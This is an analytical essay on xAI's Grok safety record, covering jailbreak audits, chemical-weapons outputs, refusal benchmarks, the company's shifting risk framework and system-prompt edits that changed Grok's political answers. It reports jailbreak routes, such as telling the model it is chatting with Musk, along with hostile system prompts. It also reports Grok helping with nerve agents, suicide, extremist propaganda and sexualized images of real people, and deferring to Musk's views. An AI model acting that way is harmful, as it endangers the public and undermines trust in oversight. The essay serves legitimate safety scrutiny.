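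Holistic AI's jailbreak results reveal little about how a model handles plain requests. The company also published results for o1 and R1 on a set of 237 prompts, and R1 gave 27 unsafe replies. If the set includes the 37 jailbreaks, as the numbers suggest, R1 gave 25 of those replies to the jailbreaks and only 2 to the other 200 prompts, while o1 gave 5 unsafe replies to the same 200. On that reading, R1 was slightly safer than o1 on the other prompts despite doing badly against jailbreaks, though the audit does not describe those prompts. Holistic AI listed Grok 3's result on the larger set as "TBA" because xAI had not yet opened the API needed for the rest of the test.

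Both companies sell protection against the failures they found, so a dramatic result is good advertising for either. Adversa AI offers a red-teaming platform, and Holistic AI's recommendations for Grok 3 included regular audits using its own product. This commercial interest is a reason to want the prompts and replies published, but it doesn't mean the count of 36 out of 37 is wrong.

Zvi, who had no such product to sell, also found Grok 3 trivially easy to jailbreak. In *Grok Grok* he reported that an insult could be enough, and he asked why telling the model that it was chatting with Elon Musk should persuade it to discuss making nuclear weapons. xAI's acceptable use policy forbade anyone to circumvent Grok's safeguards without xAI's "official blessing", so people who tried to jailbreak the model risked breaking the rules themselves. Neither Adversa AI nor Holistic AI mentions having had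 permission. If they had none, their own jailbreaking was the clearest breach of an xAI rule in these tests. The ban makes sense against criminals, but if outside researchers had obeyed it, only xAI would have judged how well its safeguards worked.

Ekenstam's report is much more alarming than the audits and harder to assess. He wrote that Grok gave him "hundreds of pages of detailed instructions" for chemical weapons of mass destruction, with a list of suppliers, and that one compound could kill millions of people. He also said it produced several plans for assassinating Musk and other well-known people. Neither VentureBeat nor The Daily Dot reports how he worded his requests, how many he made, or whether a chemist checked the answers.

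The last omission matters because length and confidence are poor evidence that instructions would work. The Daily Dot reported another user's posts about a similar chat, which moved from drugs to nerve gas and ended with Grok naming a chemical weapon it had invented. Someone else used an easy jailbreak to get a guide to petrol bombs and plans for a home missile-defense system. The petrol-bomb guide was presumably realistic and the missile-defense plans were not, but a reader without expertise would have trouble judging how realistic the nerve-gas material was. An automated summary in the OECD's incident log nevertheless uses a broad definition of harm, counting the chemical-weapons episode as harm that has already happened because Grok wrote the instructions and a developer showed them in public.

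xAI reacted quickly. Ekenstam, who said that he and about nine others had been trying to reach the company, soon reported that it had added guardrails. It was "still possible to work around some of it", he wrote, but the "triggers" seemed to be working. That word suggests a filter or new instructions, and a few days would have been very short for retraining. xAI could certainly change Grok 3's instructions at short notice, since users discovered the same weekend that someone there had told the model to ignore sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, an episode described by Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

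As Zvi pointed out, xAI could patch or even withdraw Grok 3 because the model was closed. The patch made the model slightly stricter after bad publicity, but no published rule had changed to require it. The only recent change to xAI's texts, the exception of February 20, came within a week of the patch and slightly loosened the written rule by permitting more answers.

### Public facts and a search tool

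The chemical-weapons report, unlike the jailbreak tests, raises the question of whether any rule forbade Grok to compile a weapons guide from public information. Along with Grok 3, xAI had launched DeepSearch, an agent that searches the web, compares what it finds and writes a report. A user might openly ask it for a complete guide to making a chemical weapon, and it might then read public pages, discard the unreliable ones, put the steps in order and add a list of suppliers. Every fact in the guide would already have been on the web. Ekenstam's hundreds of pages and list of suppliers look like the product of such a tool, although the press reports do not establish that he used DeepSearch.

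Under the acceptable use policy, whether a request for the guide breaks the rules depends on the user's purpose. A terrorist who asks for it to make the weapon has broken the ban on developing chemical weapons, but a novelist who asks out of curiosity and does nothing more with it has probably broken no rule. Grok would have written the same guide for both. The consumer terms give the same result and also make the user responsible for the text Grok produced.

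The Seoul commitments come closer, because they required xAI to consider the setting in which it deployed a model as well as what the model could do. A search tool is part of that setting, and someone using it to gather instructions for a weapon is foreseeable misuse, so xAI should have tested for this before the launch and decided how much risk it would accept. But if it did so and judged the risk tolerable, the commitments allowed it to let DeepSearch write the guide.

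The February 10 draft would have covered the request if Grok 3 had been within its scope. A step-by-step guide to a chemical weapon carries a foreseeable risk of helping someone develop one, and the draft did not yet have an exception for public facts. But the request would have called for "heightened safeguards", which do not always require a refusal. The draft's sentence about robust refusals concerned malicious use, which was not the novelist's purpose.

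The second version of the draft is harder to apply to this case because its exception for easily available information can be read in two ways. The exception might apply to the separate facts, in which case Grok could write the guide, since a search would turn up each one. Or it might apply to what the user asked for, which was the whole guide, checked and in order. That is not "readily and easily available" if no such guide is already on the web.

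The second meaning is the better one. A tool that searches the web makes almost any public fact easy to find, so under the first meaning the exception would cover nearly everything the tool found, leaving the rule with little effect. xAI's advertising also supports the second meaning. xAI promised that DeepSearch would take users "far beyond a browser search", so it can't easily argue that the tool's output is no more than a browser search would have given.

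Specialists disagree about how much it helps a would-be attacker to have public facts assembled. James Milnes, a former chemical and biological weapons specialist at Britain's Ministry of Defence and NATO, told LBC, commenting on a later version of Grok, that most of the knowledge had been in open literature for years. He thought the real obstacles were intent, materials and practical skill, and that AI could "speed up learning" without replacing "real capability". An expert quoted in RUSI's *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons* thought that Grok's information removed the mystery of laboratory work and so "widens the pool of potential users". The information also included warnings about what gets people caught.

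Milnes grants that AI speeds up learning, and for someone who would otherwise have given up, that help may be decisive. His point about materials and skill is a good reason to doubt that a long printout could kill millions of people by itself. It is a weaker reason to exempt the printout from a refusal rule, because the list of suppliers and the warnings about getting caught address the practical obstacles he has in mind. Some people who replied to the reports of Grok's weapons answers took the opposite view, which Zvi summarizes as "it was going to proliferate anyway, who cares". xAI's exception is based on roughly the same reasoning.

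Both versions of the draft excluded Grok 3, so the argument over the exception doesn't decide the case. No published xAI rule forbade the model to assemble the guide. Nor did any forbid the drug recipes, the instructions for petrol bombs or the advice about a dead body, most of which would have fallen outside the draft even if it had applied, because they don't threaten mass violence. This weakens the enforcement view as an explanation of Grok 3's replies, because xAI can hardly have failed to enforce on the model a rule it had written only for customers. But the complaint that nobody outside the company could see it follow through on its promises to assess and test its models still stands.

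### What xAI later conceded

Six months later, xAI itself supplied the best evidence that the testers had been right about the model. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August 20, the company wrote that previous generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity", which it called undesirable.

xAI had better access to the models than any outsider, and it had no audits to sell. It gave no compliance rate and did not name Grok 3, but Grok 3 was the generation immediately before Grok 4, and it is hard to read the sentence as leaving it out. The choice of the word "willingness" is informative too. xAI lists a second weakness separately, that outsiders could hijack earlier Groks by planting instructions in the material they read, and it measures resistance to jailbreaks apart from ordinary refusals. So the admission most naturally describes what earlier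 models did when a user simply asked. None of the three tests of February 2025 had measured that. Adversa AI and Holistic AI had used jailbreaks throughout, and nobody knows what Ekenstam typed.

The admission also makes xAI's February sentence about training Grok to "robustly refuse" look worse on either reading. If xAI meant its existing models, the training had not worked. If it meant only future models, Grok 3 users had no assurance that xAI had trained their model to refuse at all.

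xAI had promised spicy and politically incorrect answers from Grok, but it never advertised help with crime. When Ekenstam's posts spread, the company patched the model within days, and by August it was describing the old behavior as a defect. These facts count against the simplest form of the priorities view, in which xAI wanted a chatbot that would answer anything. The evidence is still consistent with a milder form, in which xAI cared enough about such answers to fix them once they became embarrassing, but not enough to write a rule against them before it launched Grok 3.

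## Whether Grok refused more after xAI set a numerical limit

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Six weeks later it published a rule about what its models should refuse, along with a numerical limit for questions about biological and chemical weapons. Grok did refuse more after that. However, xAI had begun adding safeguards before it published the limit, and when it dropped the limit in 2026, its next models still refused nearly all of these questions.

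### Grok 4 before the limit

xAI launched Grok 4, like Grok 3, without a safety report. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote that the company did not reply when Fortune asked whether a report existed or would appear. The tests for dangerous capabilities that Hendrycks said xAI had run would not have filled the gap, because they measure what a model can do, and a model can know a great deal about nerve agents and still refuse to discuss them.

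*xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* describes nearly plain requests made to Grok 4 on July 10 and 11. The model explained how to make two nerve agents and an illegal opioid, helped with growing plague bacteria, outlined a nuclear bomb and wrote extremist propaganda. It also gave instructions for suicide in response to a vaguer request that never mentioned it.

Grok 4 shows users a summary of its reasoning. In several of these cases, the summary described the request as dangerous or illegal, but the model answered anyway. If the summaries are accurate, Grok 4 could recognize harmful requests but did not tend to refuse them. A developer can easily fix this by instructing the model to refuse requests it already recognizes as harmful.

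The tester gave one example of most kinds of request, without saying how many attempts each took. The test therefore shows that Grok 4 would answer such requests, but not how often. The tester did not try the same requests on rival models, and left out malicious code, child safety and advanced work on biological weapons.

By July 15, xAI had added what the tester called rudimentary keyword filters for chemical, biological and self-harm requests, but they stopped none of the methods in the post. The tester then spoke to a member of xAI's safety staff, but saw no further change by July 16. One comment under the post said that xAI had always meant filters to catch these requests and that they "just work poorly". If so, xAI did not intend Grok to answer them.

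In *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (2025), the security company SplxAI tested how a system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, affected Grok 4. It ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and scored the model from 0 to 100 on several scales. Without a system prompt, Grok 4 scored 0.42 on safety, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 18.04. With a basic system prompt, Grok 4's safety score rose to 98.81.

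SplxAI sells a tool that rewrites system prompts to make them harder to defeat. With a prompt from that tool, Grok 4 scored 100 on safety, only slightly better than with a short, ordinary prompt. SplxAI did not publish a score for GPT-4o with a system prompt, so its results don't show whether Grok 4 depended on its prompt more than other models did. The prompt was also for a finance chatbot, which might decline to discuss explosives because they are off topic.

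Even so, comparing Grok 4 with itself is useful because the model stayed the same while the instructions changed. Programmers could use Grok 4 without a system prompt, while people using the Grok app got xAI's prompt. The July tester mentions paying $30 for access, which suggests they used the app. If so, Grok 4 had a system prompt when it gave its worst answers, and xAI had not instructed it clearly enough in that prompt to refuse.

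### What xAI promised in August

On August 20, xAI published its final Risk Management Framework and a model card for Grok 4. Unlike the February draft, the framework applied to models already in use. In its broadest rule, the basic refusal policy, xAI said it would train and instruct its models to refuse requests that showed "clear intent" to commit a crime that could seriously harm others. The model card listed violent crime, child sexual exploitation, fraud and hacking as examples.

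The policy applies to requests that show "clear" criminal intent, and xAI wanted Grok to answer people who were merely curious. Several of the July requests came with an educational excuse, so they arguably did not show such intent. Under this policy alone, Grok could have answered them again.

For biological and chemical weapons, xAI added a rule that depended on the subject as well as the user's intent. It listed five steps towards such a weapon for which its models should not give detailed information or substantial help:

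- planning how to create a pathogen or chemical weapon that could do severe harm

- getting around the controls on restricted supplies and equipment

- acquiring or producing pathogens and chemicals on official control lists

- understanding how certain pathogens become more transmissible or more virulent

- carrying out laboratory methods specific to pathogens that infect animals.

xAI said that AI-powered filters watched conversations for these topics and replied with a brief refusal. An educational excuse should make no difference to such a filter, so this rule would have covered the July answers about nerve agents and probably the one about plague. It would not have covered the opioid or the propaganda. xAI also set no comparable steps for nuclear weapons, which it thought its models did little to advance, or for hacking, where it relied on the basic refusal policy because its models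 were still weaker than human professionals.

The framework kept February's exception for information that anyone can easily find, so it remained unclear whether the exception covered weapons guides assembled from public facts. xAI also wrote that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific training data", which is hard to reconcile with the July results.

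### How strict the limit was

The numerical limit applied to the restricted subjects. xAI had developed a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry with SecureBio, an organization that works on preventing pandemics. xAI required an answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" before deploying a system. This was the first release limit for refusals that xAI had stated as a number.

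The strictness of a limit like this depends partly on the number of questions. Suppose a model answers exactly 5% of restricted queries and each result is independent. The chance that it refuses *n* queries in a row is

0.95^*n*,

which is about 5.1% for 58 queries and 4.9% for 59. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5% therefore needs about 59 queries, with no answers at all. If the model answers one, the tester needs 93.

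xAI published neither the questions nor their number. If there were only 20, a model that really answers 10% of such questions would still have a 12% chance of refusing them all and passing. Persistent users are another problem. At a true rate of 4%, which is within the limit, someone who asks 20 restricted questions has about a 56% chance of getting at least one answer, again assuming independence.

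It is unclear whether the limit covered jailbreaks, and the answer matters for judging Grok 4.1, which xAI released that November. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the filter missed 3% of restricted biology queries and 0% of restricted chemistry queries when xAI asked plainly. When xAI added an attack, the filter missed 20% of the biology queries and 12% of the chemistry queries.

The model may still refuse a query that gets past the filter. For the whole system to answer fewer than 5% of the disguised biology queries, Grok 4.1 would have had to refuse more than three-quarters of those the filter missed. That is quite possible, since the model refused about 98% of the more general harmful requests in xAI's tests with jailbreaks. But xAI gave no figure for the model and filter together.

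The limit is most naturally read as applying only to plain queries, because xAI discussed jailbreaks elsewhere in the framework and set no number for them. On that reading, Grok 4.1's filter alone was enough to meet the limit. A limit that excludes jailbreaks also offers less protection, because someone who wants a weapon has good reason to disguise the question.

The limit was not absolute, because xAI wrote that the expected benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. xAI had put Grok 4 on sale six weeks before announcing the limit. The model card it published with the framework did not include the rate at which Grok 4 answered restricted queries, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the model met the limit at the time of the announcement.

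### xAI's results for Grok 4 to Grok 4.20

xAI published more about its general refusal set, a collection of thousands of harmful requests with another model as grader. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company described the set as measuring willingness to help with serious crimes, such as distributing child sexual abuse material. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, added an automated audit of all three models in the table below.

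The figures are compliance rates in percent. Cells with two figures cover two versions of the model: Grok 4 through the programming interface (API) and on the web, Grok 4.1 with and without step-by-step reasoning, and Grok 4.20 as one agent and as several.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's refusal set, plain requests | 0 / 0 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| Same set, jailbreak in the user's message | 0 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
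| Same set, jailbreak in the system prompt | 1 (API only) | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| AgentHarm, no jailbreak | 14 (API only) | 14 / 4 | 30 (one agent) |
| Automated audit, chat | 19 | 33 | 14 |
| Automated audit, agent tasks | 16 | 24 | 18 |
| Automated audit, hostile system prompt | 16 | 20 | 32 |

The rise from 0% for Grok 4 to 7% for Grok 4.1 on plain requests does not show that the newer model was worse, because the two figures cover different sets of prompts. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier model cards had reported results only for the English prompts, although the test also included Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. xAI corrected the error and warned that the new figures were not directly comparable with the old ones. It did not publish corrected figures for Grok 4, so the model it was selling when it set the limit has no full result on the company's main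 refusal test.

The 1-in-20 limit applied only to the restricted questions about biology and chemistry, so the 7% did not breach it either. xAI set no limit for ordinary crimes like fraud.

Grok 4.1 answered fewer requests under jailbreaks than when xAI asked plainly, possibly because of how xAI designed the test. xAI says it measured whether jailbreaks made the model answer requests that it "previously would have refused". If xAI left out the requests that Grok 4.1 had already answered, the jailbreak figures count only additional failures.

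The audit is a better guide to change over time because xAI applied it to all three models. Grok 4 violated the rules on misuse in 19% of the chat scenarios, Grok 4.1 in 33% and Grok 4.20 in 14%. xAI trained Grok 4 before publishing the limit and released the other two afterwards, so the first model after the limit did worse on this test than the one before it. But the audit covers misuse in general, so refusals may have improved on the few subjects the limit covered.

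Grok 4.20's card gives no figure for those subjects. xAI wrote only that its filter refused "almost all direct requests" for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. The limit was still in force, but readers could no longer check whether Grok met it.

### One model with rates of 0%, 14% and 30%

Grok 4.20 answered 0% of plain requests in xAI's refusal set, 14% in the automated chat audit and 30% on AgentHarm, an outside benchmark of malicious tasks for agents. All three results can be right because the tests covered different situations.

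xAI's refusal set consists of single requests that break its own policy. xAI had trained Grok 4.20 on examples of reasoning about that policy, then rewarded it for handling harmless and harmful queries correctly. The test therefore closely resembled the training. The reported 0.00 is also a rounded figure: in a set of 3,000 prompts, 14 harmful answers would still round to 0.00.

In the chat audit, a program built on Petri 2.0, an auditing tool published by Anthropic, turned handwritten starting points into detailed scenarios that pressured the model. A model that reliably refuses a direct question may still comply after a longer exchange or in a more convincing setting. Because the program searches for such settings, its 14% result is not an estimate of how often Grok 4.20 would help ordinary users do harm.

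AgentHarm requires the model to carry out tasks, not just answer questions. The requests are openly malicious, so disguise can't explain the 30%. Most likely, refusals learned in conversation carried over poorly to tasks with tools. Some tasks may also have fallen outside xAI's policy, since other researchers wrote them. xAI offered no explanation but said it would explore further measures such as real-time monitoring.

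The AgentHarm rate rose from 14% for Grok 4 to 30% for Grok 4.20, but part of the rise could be due to a difference in set-up. Grok 4 was tested with safety instructions in its system prompt, and the Grok 4.20 card does not make clear whether the later test included them.

Grok 4.20's violation rate on the audit's agent tasks rose from 18% to 32% when xAI added system prompts that encouraged misuse. With such prompts, Grok 4's rate stayed at 16% and Grok 4.1's fell from 24% to 20%. xAI attributed Grok 4.20's increase to a side effect of its training, which had made the model better at following system prompts in general.

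xAI reported no experiment that isolates this cause, but the explanation fits the earlier results. In 2025, a system prompt had been the quickest way to make Grok 4 refuse. The more closely a model follows its system prompt, the better this method works for xAI, and the better it works for a customer who writes a harmful prompt. Customers who build their own products on the API can write one, while people who use Grok on xAI's website generally can't.

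Grok 4.20 complied with none of the requests in xAI's refusal set when standard jailbreaks were placed in the system prompt. The audit's hostile system prompts worked much better, possibly because they accompanied detailed scenarios. A developer who looked only at the refusal set would have concluded that hostile system prompts were no longer a problem.

### Grok 4.5 and later models

xAI, which had by then become SpaceXAI, replaced most of these tests in July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on July 8, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated July 14. A six-day wait for safety results was a clear improvement on the six weeks that Grok 4's users had waited. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) followed on August 12, and the company corrected some of its results five days later.

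The next table shows the corrected results, again as compliance rates in percent. For biology and chemistry, SpaceXAI reported the share of dangerous queries refused, so the table subtracts that share from 100.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests, in six languages | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| StrongREJECT | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Long jailbreaks, mostly over several messages | not reported | 1.0 |
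| Dangerous biology queries | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Dangerous chemistry queries | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Self-harm | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| HackerBench, harmful or dual-use hacking requests | 7.8 | 6.9 |

The old refusal set used requests with clear criminal intent, whereas the new set of general requests also includes some whose intent is well hidden. Grok 4.6's rate of 0.93% therefore does not show that it was less safe than Grok 4.20, which had a rate of 0% on the old set. The improvement from 1.10% to 0.93% is small. In a set of 3,000 requests, it would mean 28 harmful answers instead of 33.

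Resistance to jailbreaks improved on one test and worsened on another. Grok 4.6 almost never complied with the standard jailbreaks (0.04%), which included published attacks and others that the company had found itself. But its compliance on StrongREJECT rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. If SpaceXAI used each of the benchmark's 313 prompts once, that is an increase from about 5 answers to about 12. An increase that small could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat the 0.04% as a general measure of jailbreak resistance.

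Grok looks best against its rivals on HackerBench, a set of hacking tasks that SpaceXAI wrote itself. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the requests that the company thought a model should refuse, compared with 22.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 25.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 35.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok refused none of the harmless tasks.

That is a good result, and surprising for a company that had advertised fewer restrictions. But some of the requests are borderline or could serve either defense or attack. A rival whose rules allow some of these requests from security professionals would count as failing even when it followed those rules.

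The Grok 4.5 card also reports results on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. There, however, Claude Opus 4.8 refused every task with its safeguards on. Whether Grok or Claude is stricter about hacking therefore depends on the task.

SpaceXAI did not report results from AgentHarm or the automated audit for Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.6. The long jailbreak tests may measure some of the same behavior, but readers can't tell whether the company fixed the weaknesses Grok 4.20 showed on agent tasks and under hostile system prompts.

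Most of these figures also come from xAI. One exception is a set of radiological and nuclear questions run by the data company Scale AI, on which both models scored 97.9% for refusal accuracy. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to test its refusals, but the model's card did not include their findings.

Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media for families, reported in January after an independent assessment that the Grok app directed users to help or to trusted adults only after the most explicit mentions of self-harm. SpaceXAI's later self-harm test counts a refusal without such a referral as a failure, and Grok 4.5 failed 0.5% of the time.

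The two results don't necessarily conflict. Common Sense Media had examined the consumer app about six months earlier, while SpaceXAI initially offered Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 through its API, coding tools and office software and planned to bring them to the app later. SpaceXAI runs some filters only in certain products, so low rates in the model cards don't guarantee low rates in the app.

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21, 2026. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the company's claim that the model set records for blocking malicious requests on HackerBench and on LatchBio, a biology benchmark. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) says the model has the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date". Grok 4.7 also has a new, larger base model and was trained for longer, and either change could have affected its refusals.

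### How the limit disappeared

By then the 1-in-20 limit was gone. xAI had revised its framework twice, in December 2025 and June 2026.

| Provision | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic refusal policy | Clear intent to commit crimes that risk severe harm to others | Same | Clear intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity" |
| Limit on restricted answers | Under 1 in 20 | Same | None |
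| Restricted steps in biology and chemistry | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Exception for public information | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harm of most concern | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No figure |

xAI (2025) wrote the December version to comply with a new California law on frontier AI, from which it took the lower casualty figure. The rules on refusals hardly changed. xAI (2026) then rewrote much of the framework in June, using terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It removed the 1-in-20 limit and put no other number in its place.

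In some respects the new text is stricter. It requires heightened safeguards for requests for help making a common chemical weapon, and Grok can no longer answer them on the ground that the information is public. xAI also promised to release a model only if it judged the risks acceptable, whereas earlier versions allowed for benefits that outweighed a bad result. But xAI alone decides which risks are acceptable. The framework doesn't state the thresholds it refers to, so outsiders can't check SpaceXAI's later report that Grok 4.6 scored below the "safety thresholds" on dangerous knowledge.

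The new wording of the basic refusal policy is hard to take literally. Much ordinary biology and computer security is dual-use, so a model that refused all of it would be useless to many scientists and programmers. Grok did not refuse all of it. In a test without the filters and other safeguards that SpaceXAI uses in its products, Grok 4.6 answered 9.3% of the most sensitive dual-use biology questions, none of which were malicious. The cards for both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 still describe training the model to refuse clear intent to cause severe harm or commit crimes, which is close to the old rule. xAI seems to have changed the text of its policy more than what it taught the model.

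### What caused the change

Grok 4 answered openly worded requests about nerve agents in July 2025, and Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous chemistry query in SpaceXAI's test a year later. Grok very likely became better at refusing such requests, but it is much harder to show that the numerical limit caused the improvement.

xAI added its first filters in July, after public criticism and before it published the limit. By August 20 it had also put its refusal policy in Grok 4's system prompt. Either safeguard could have raised refusals without any limit, and criticism could have prompted both the safeguards and the limit. The refusal that Stein-Perlman eventually got from Grok 4 fits any of these accounts.

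The evidence about the system prompt is better. xAI reported that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when the prompt included the basic refusal policy, because the model then reasoned about the policy before answering. SplxAI had found a similarly large effect with its own prompt. The model stayed the same in both cases, so the prompt is the obvious cause. A written rule can therefore change Grok's behavior considerably if xAI includes it in the system prompt. This supports the enforcement view, which holds that a published rule has no effect until somebody applies it.

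The 1-in-20 limit would have worked differently, since it was an instruction to xAI's managers about when to release a model. If it influenced them, we would expect xAI to have sometimes delayed or retrained a model for answering too many restricted questions. The cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, which xAI released while the limit was in force, mention no such case. xAI may have retrained a model without disclosing it, or the filters may have kept every model well within the limit.

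Results after June 2026 suggest that Grok's refusals did not depend on the published limit. Grok 4.5, released eight days after the framework that dropped the limit, answered 2.1% of dangerous biology queries and 3.3% of dangerous chemistry queries, and Grok 4.6 answered none of either. Both models would have met the old limit if SpaceXAI's new questions were comparable to the restricted ones. However, xAI trained Grok 4.5 largely while the limit still applied, and may have kept the same limit internally.

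A better test would send the same plain requests, in the same languages, to Grok as it was in early July 2025, late August 2025 and July 2026, and use the same grader for all three versions. Testers would run each version with and without its system prompt and filters. This would show which safeguards produced the refusals, although only xAI's internal records could show whether the company added them because of the limit. Outsiders can't run this test unless xAI gives them access to the old versions, including the prompts and filters it used at the time.

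## How xAI's instructions changed Grok on politics and images

xAI made Grok 4 refuse far more harmful requests by putting a refusal policy in its system prompt. The company, or people working there, also used instructions to change what Grok wrote about politics, sometimes within hours. When Grok began producing sexualized pictures of real people, including children, xAI responded more slowly and left large gaps.

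### A line about Musk and Trump

In the week of Grok 3's launch, users posted screenshots of it naming Donald Trump when asked who deserved the death penalty. xAI quickly added a line to the system prompt to stop Grok commenting on such cases, as The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported. According to 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video about Grok's failures, users needed only "a little prodding" to get around that instruction.

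On February 23, 2025, users found another new instruction for Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line once users objected. Nolan reported that by the next day, Grok's answers to Fortune included the claim that Musk amplified disinformation.

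The instruction did not always work, even before its removal. The user who exposed it also got Grok 3 to criticize both men's posts, according to VentureBeat.

If Babuschkin's account is true, the episode is better evidence of loose control over the prompt than of xAI's priorities, since one employee could change Grok's answers for everyone and nobody checked. To critics, xAI seemed to guard its owner's reputation more carefully than the public's safety, because Ekenstam reported at about the same time that Grok 3 would write instructions for chemical weapons. But by Babuschkin's account, the company never decided to add the line, and it acted on both problems within days.

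xAI also had ways to control Grok other than the prompt. By April 13, Grok 2 and Grok 3 had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests the cause was further training or some other adjustment on xAI's servers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody asked xAI to be open about those methods too.

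### South Africa and the antisemitic posts

The next two failures involved @grok, the account that X users tag in a post to get a public reply. On May 14, 2025, it answered questions about a baseball player's salary and a streaming service's new name by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk has often promoted this idea, for which there is no evidence. The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

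xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt that told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. It said the change violated its internal policies and had bypassed its code review, but it did not name the person responsible. The company restored the old prompt. It also promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025) reported, and to set up round-the-clock monitoring. If xAI's account is right, it had an internal rule about prompt changes and still failed to enforce it three months after the February episode.

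The change may have affected more than Grok's answers about South Africa. Grok also questioned how many Jews the Nazis had murdered, and The Decoder suspected that the same change had instructed it to distrust "mainstream narratives". However, the only text of that instruction came from Grok, and chatbots don't reliably report their own prompts. By May 21, Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

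In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". xAI then edited the published prompt over the July 4 weekend (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). It added instructions for Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On July 8, @grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI attributed those posts to a different change. It said that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally added a set of discarded instructions to the ones Grok received. Engineers ran experiments to find out which lines mattered, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three they identified. One told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply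 like a human and keep things engaging. These last two sound harmless, but in a thread full of extremists they amounted to an instruction to join in.

xAI switched off @grok at 3:13 p.m. on July 8, about 16 hours after the update. According to the copy of its statement in *Groks instructies*, the fault was "independent of the underlying language model" and affected no other service.

Before xAI published this account, Zvi doubted in *No, Grok, No* that the sentence about political incorrectness could have caused so much by itself, and presumed that xAI had also retrained the model. He was discussing the published prompt, whereas xAI blamed lines the public had not seen. Zvi also noted that the private version of Grok had reportedly behaved normally, which fits xAI's explanation, but nobody outside the company has repeated its experiments. Publishing the prompt on GitHub gave little protection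 here, because the extra lines came in through other code.

A week later, xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that. The programmer Willison (2025) reported that xAI added an instruction requiring "independent analysis". xAI said no one had asked Grok to defer in this way, which suggests that a developer's views can influence a model even when no rule or instruction mentions them.

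### The same questions under different prompts

The New York Times tested how much xAI's published system prompts affected Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They asked Grok these questions through its programming interface, using system prompts xAI had published on different dates. If the underlying model stayed the same, any consistent change in the answers came from the prompt.

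Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". By July 11, the changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). That is at least 21 questions to the right, the direction Musk presumably wanted, and about 14 to the left. A business version of Grok that runs without xAI's prompt gave more neutral answers.

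Single answers were easier to control. WUSF (2025) reported that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates. This was a deliberate change by the head of the company, unlike the February and May edits as xAI described them.

### Sexualized images of real people

In the summer of 2025, xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Some users were already getting @grok to undress women in photographs, and the practice became widespread in December, when xAI gave all users image-editing tools. Users only had to reply to someone's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the result publicly.

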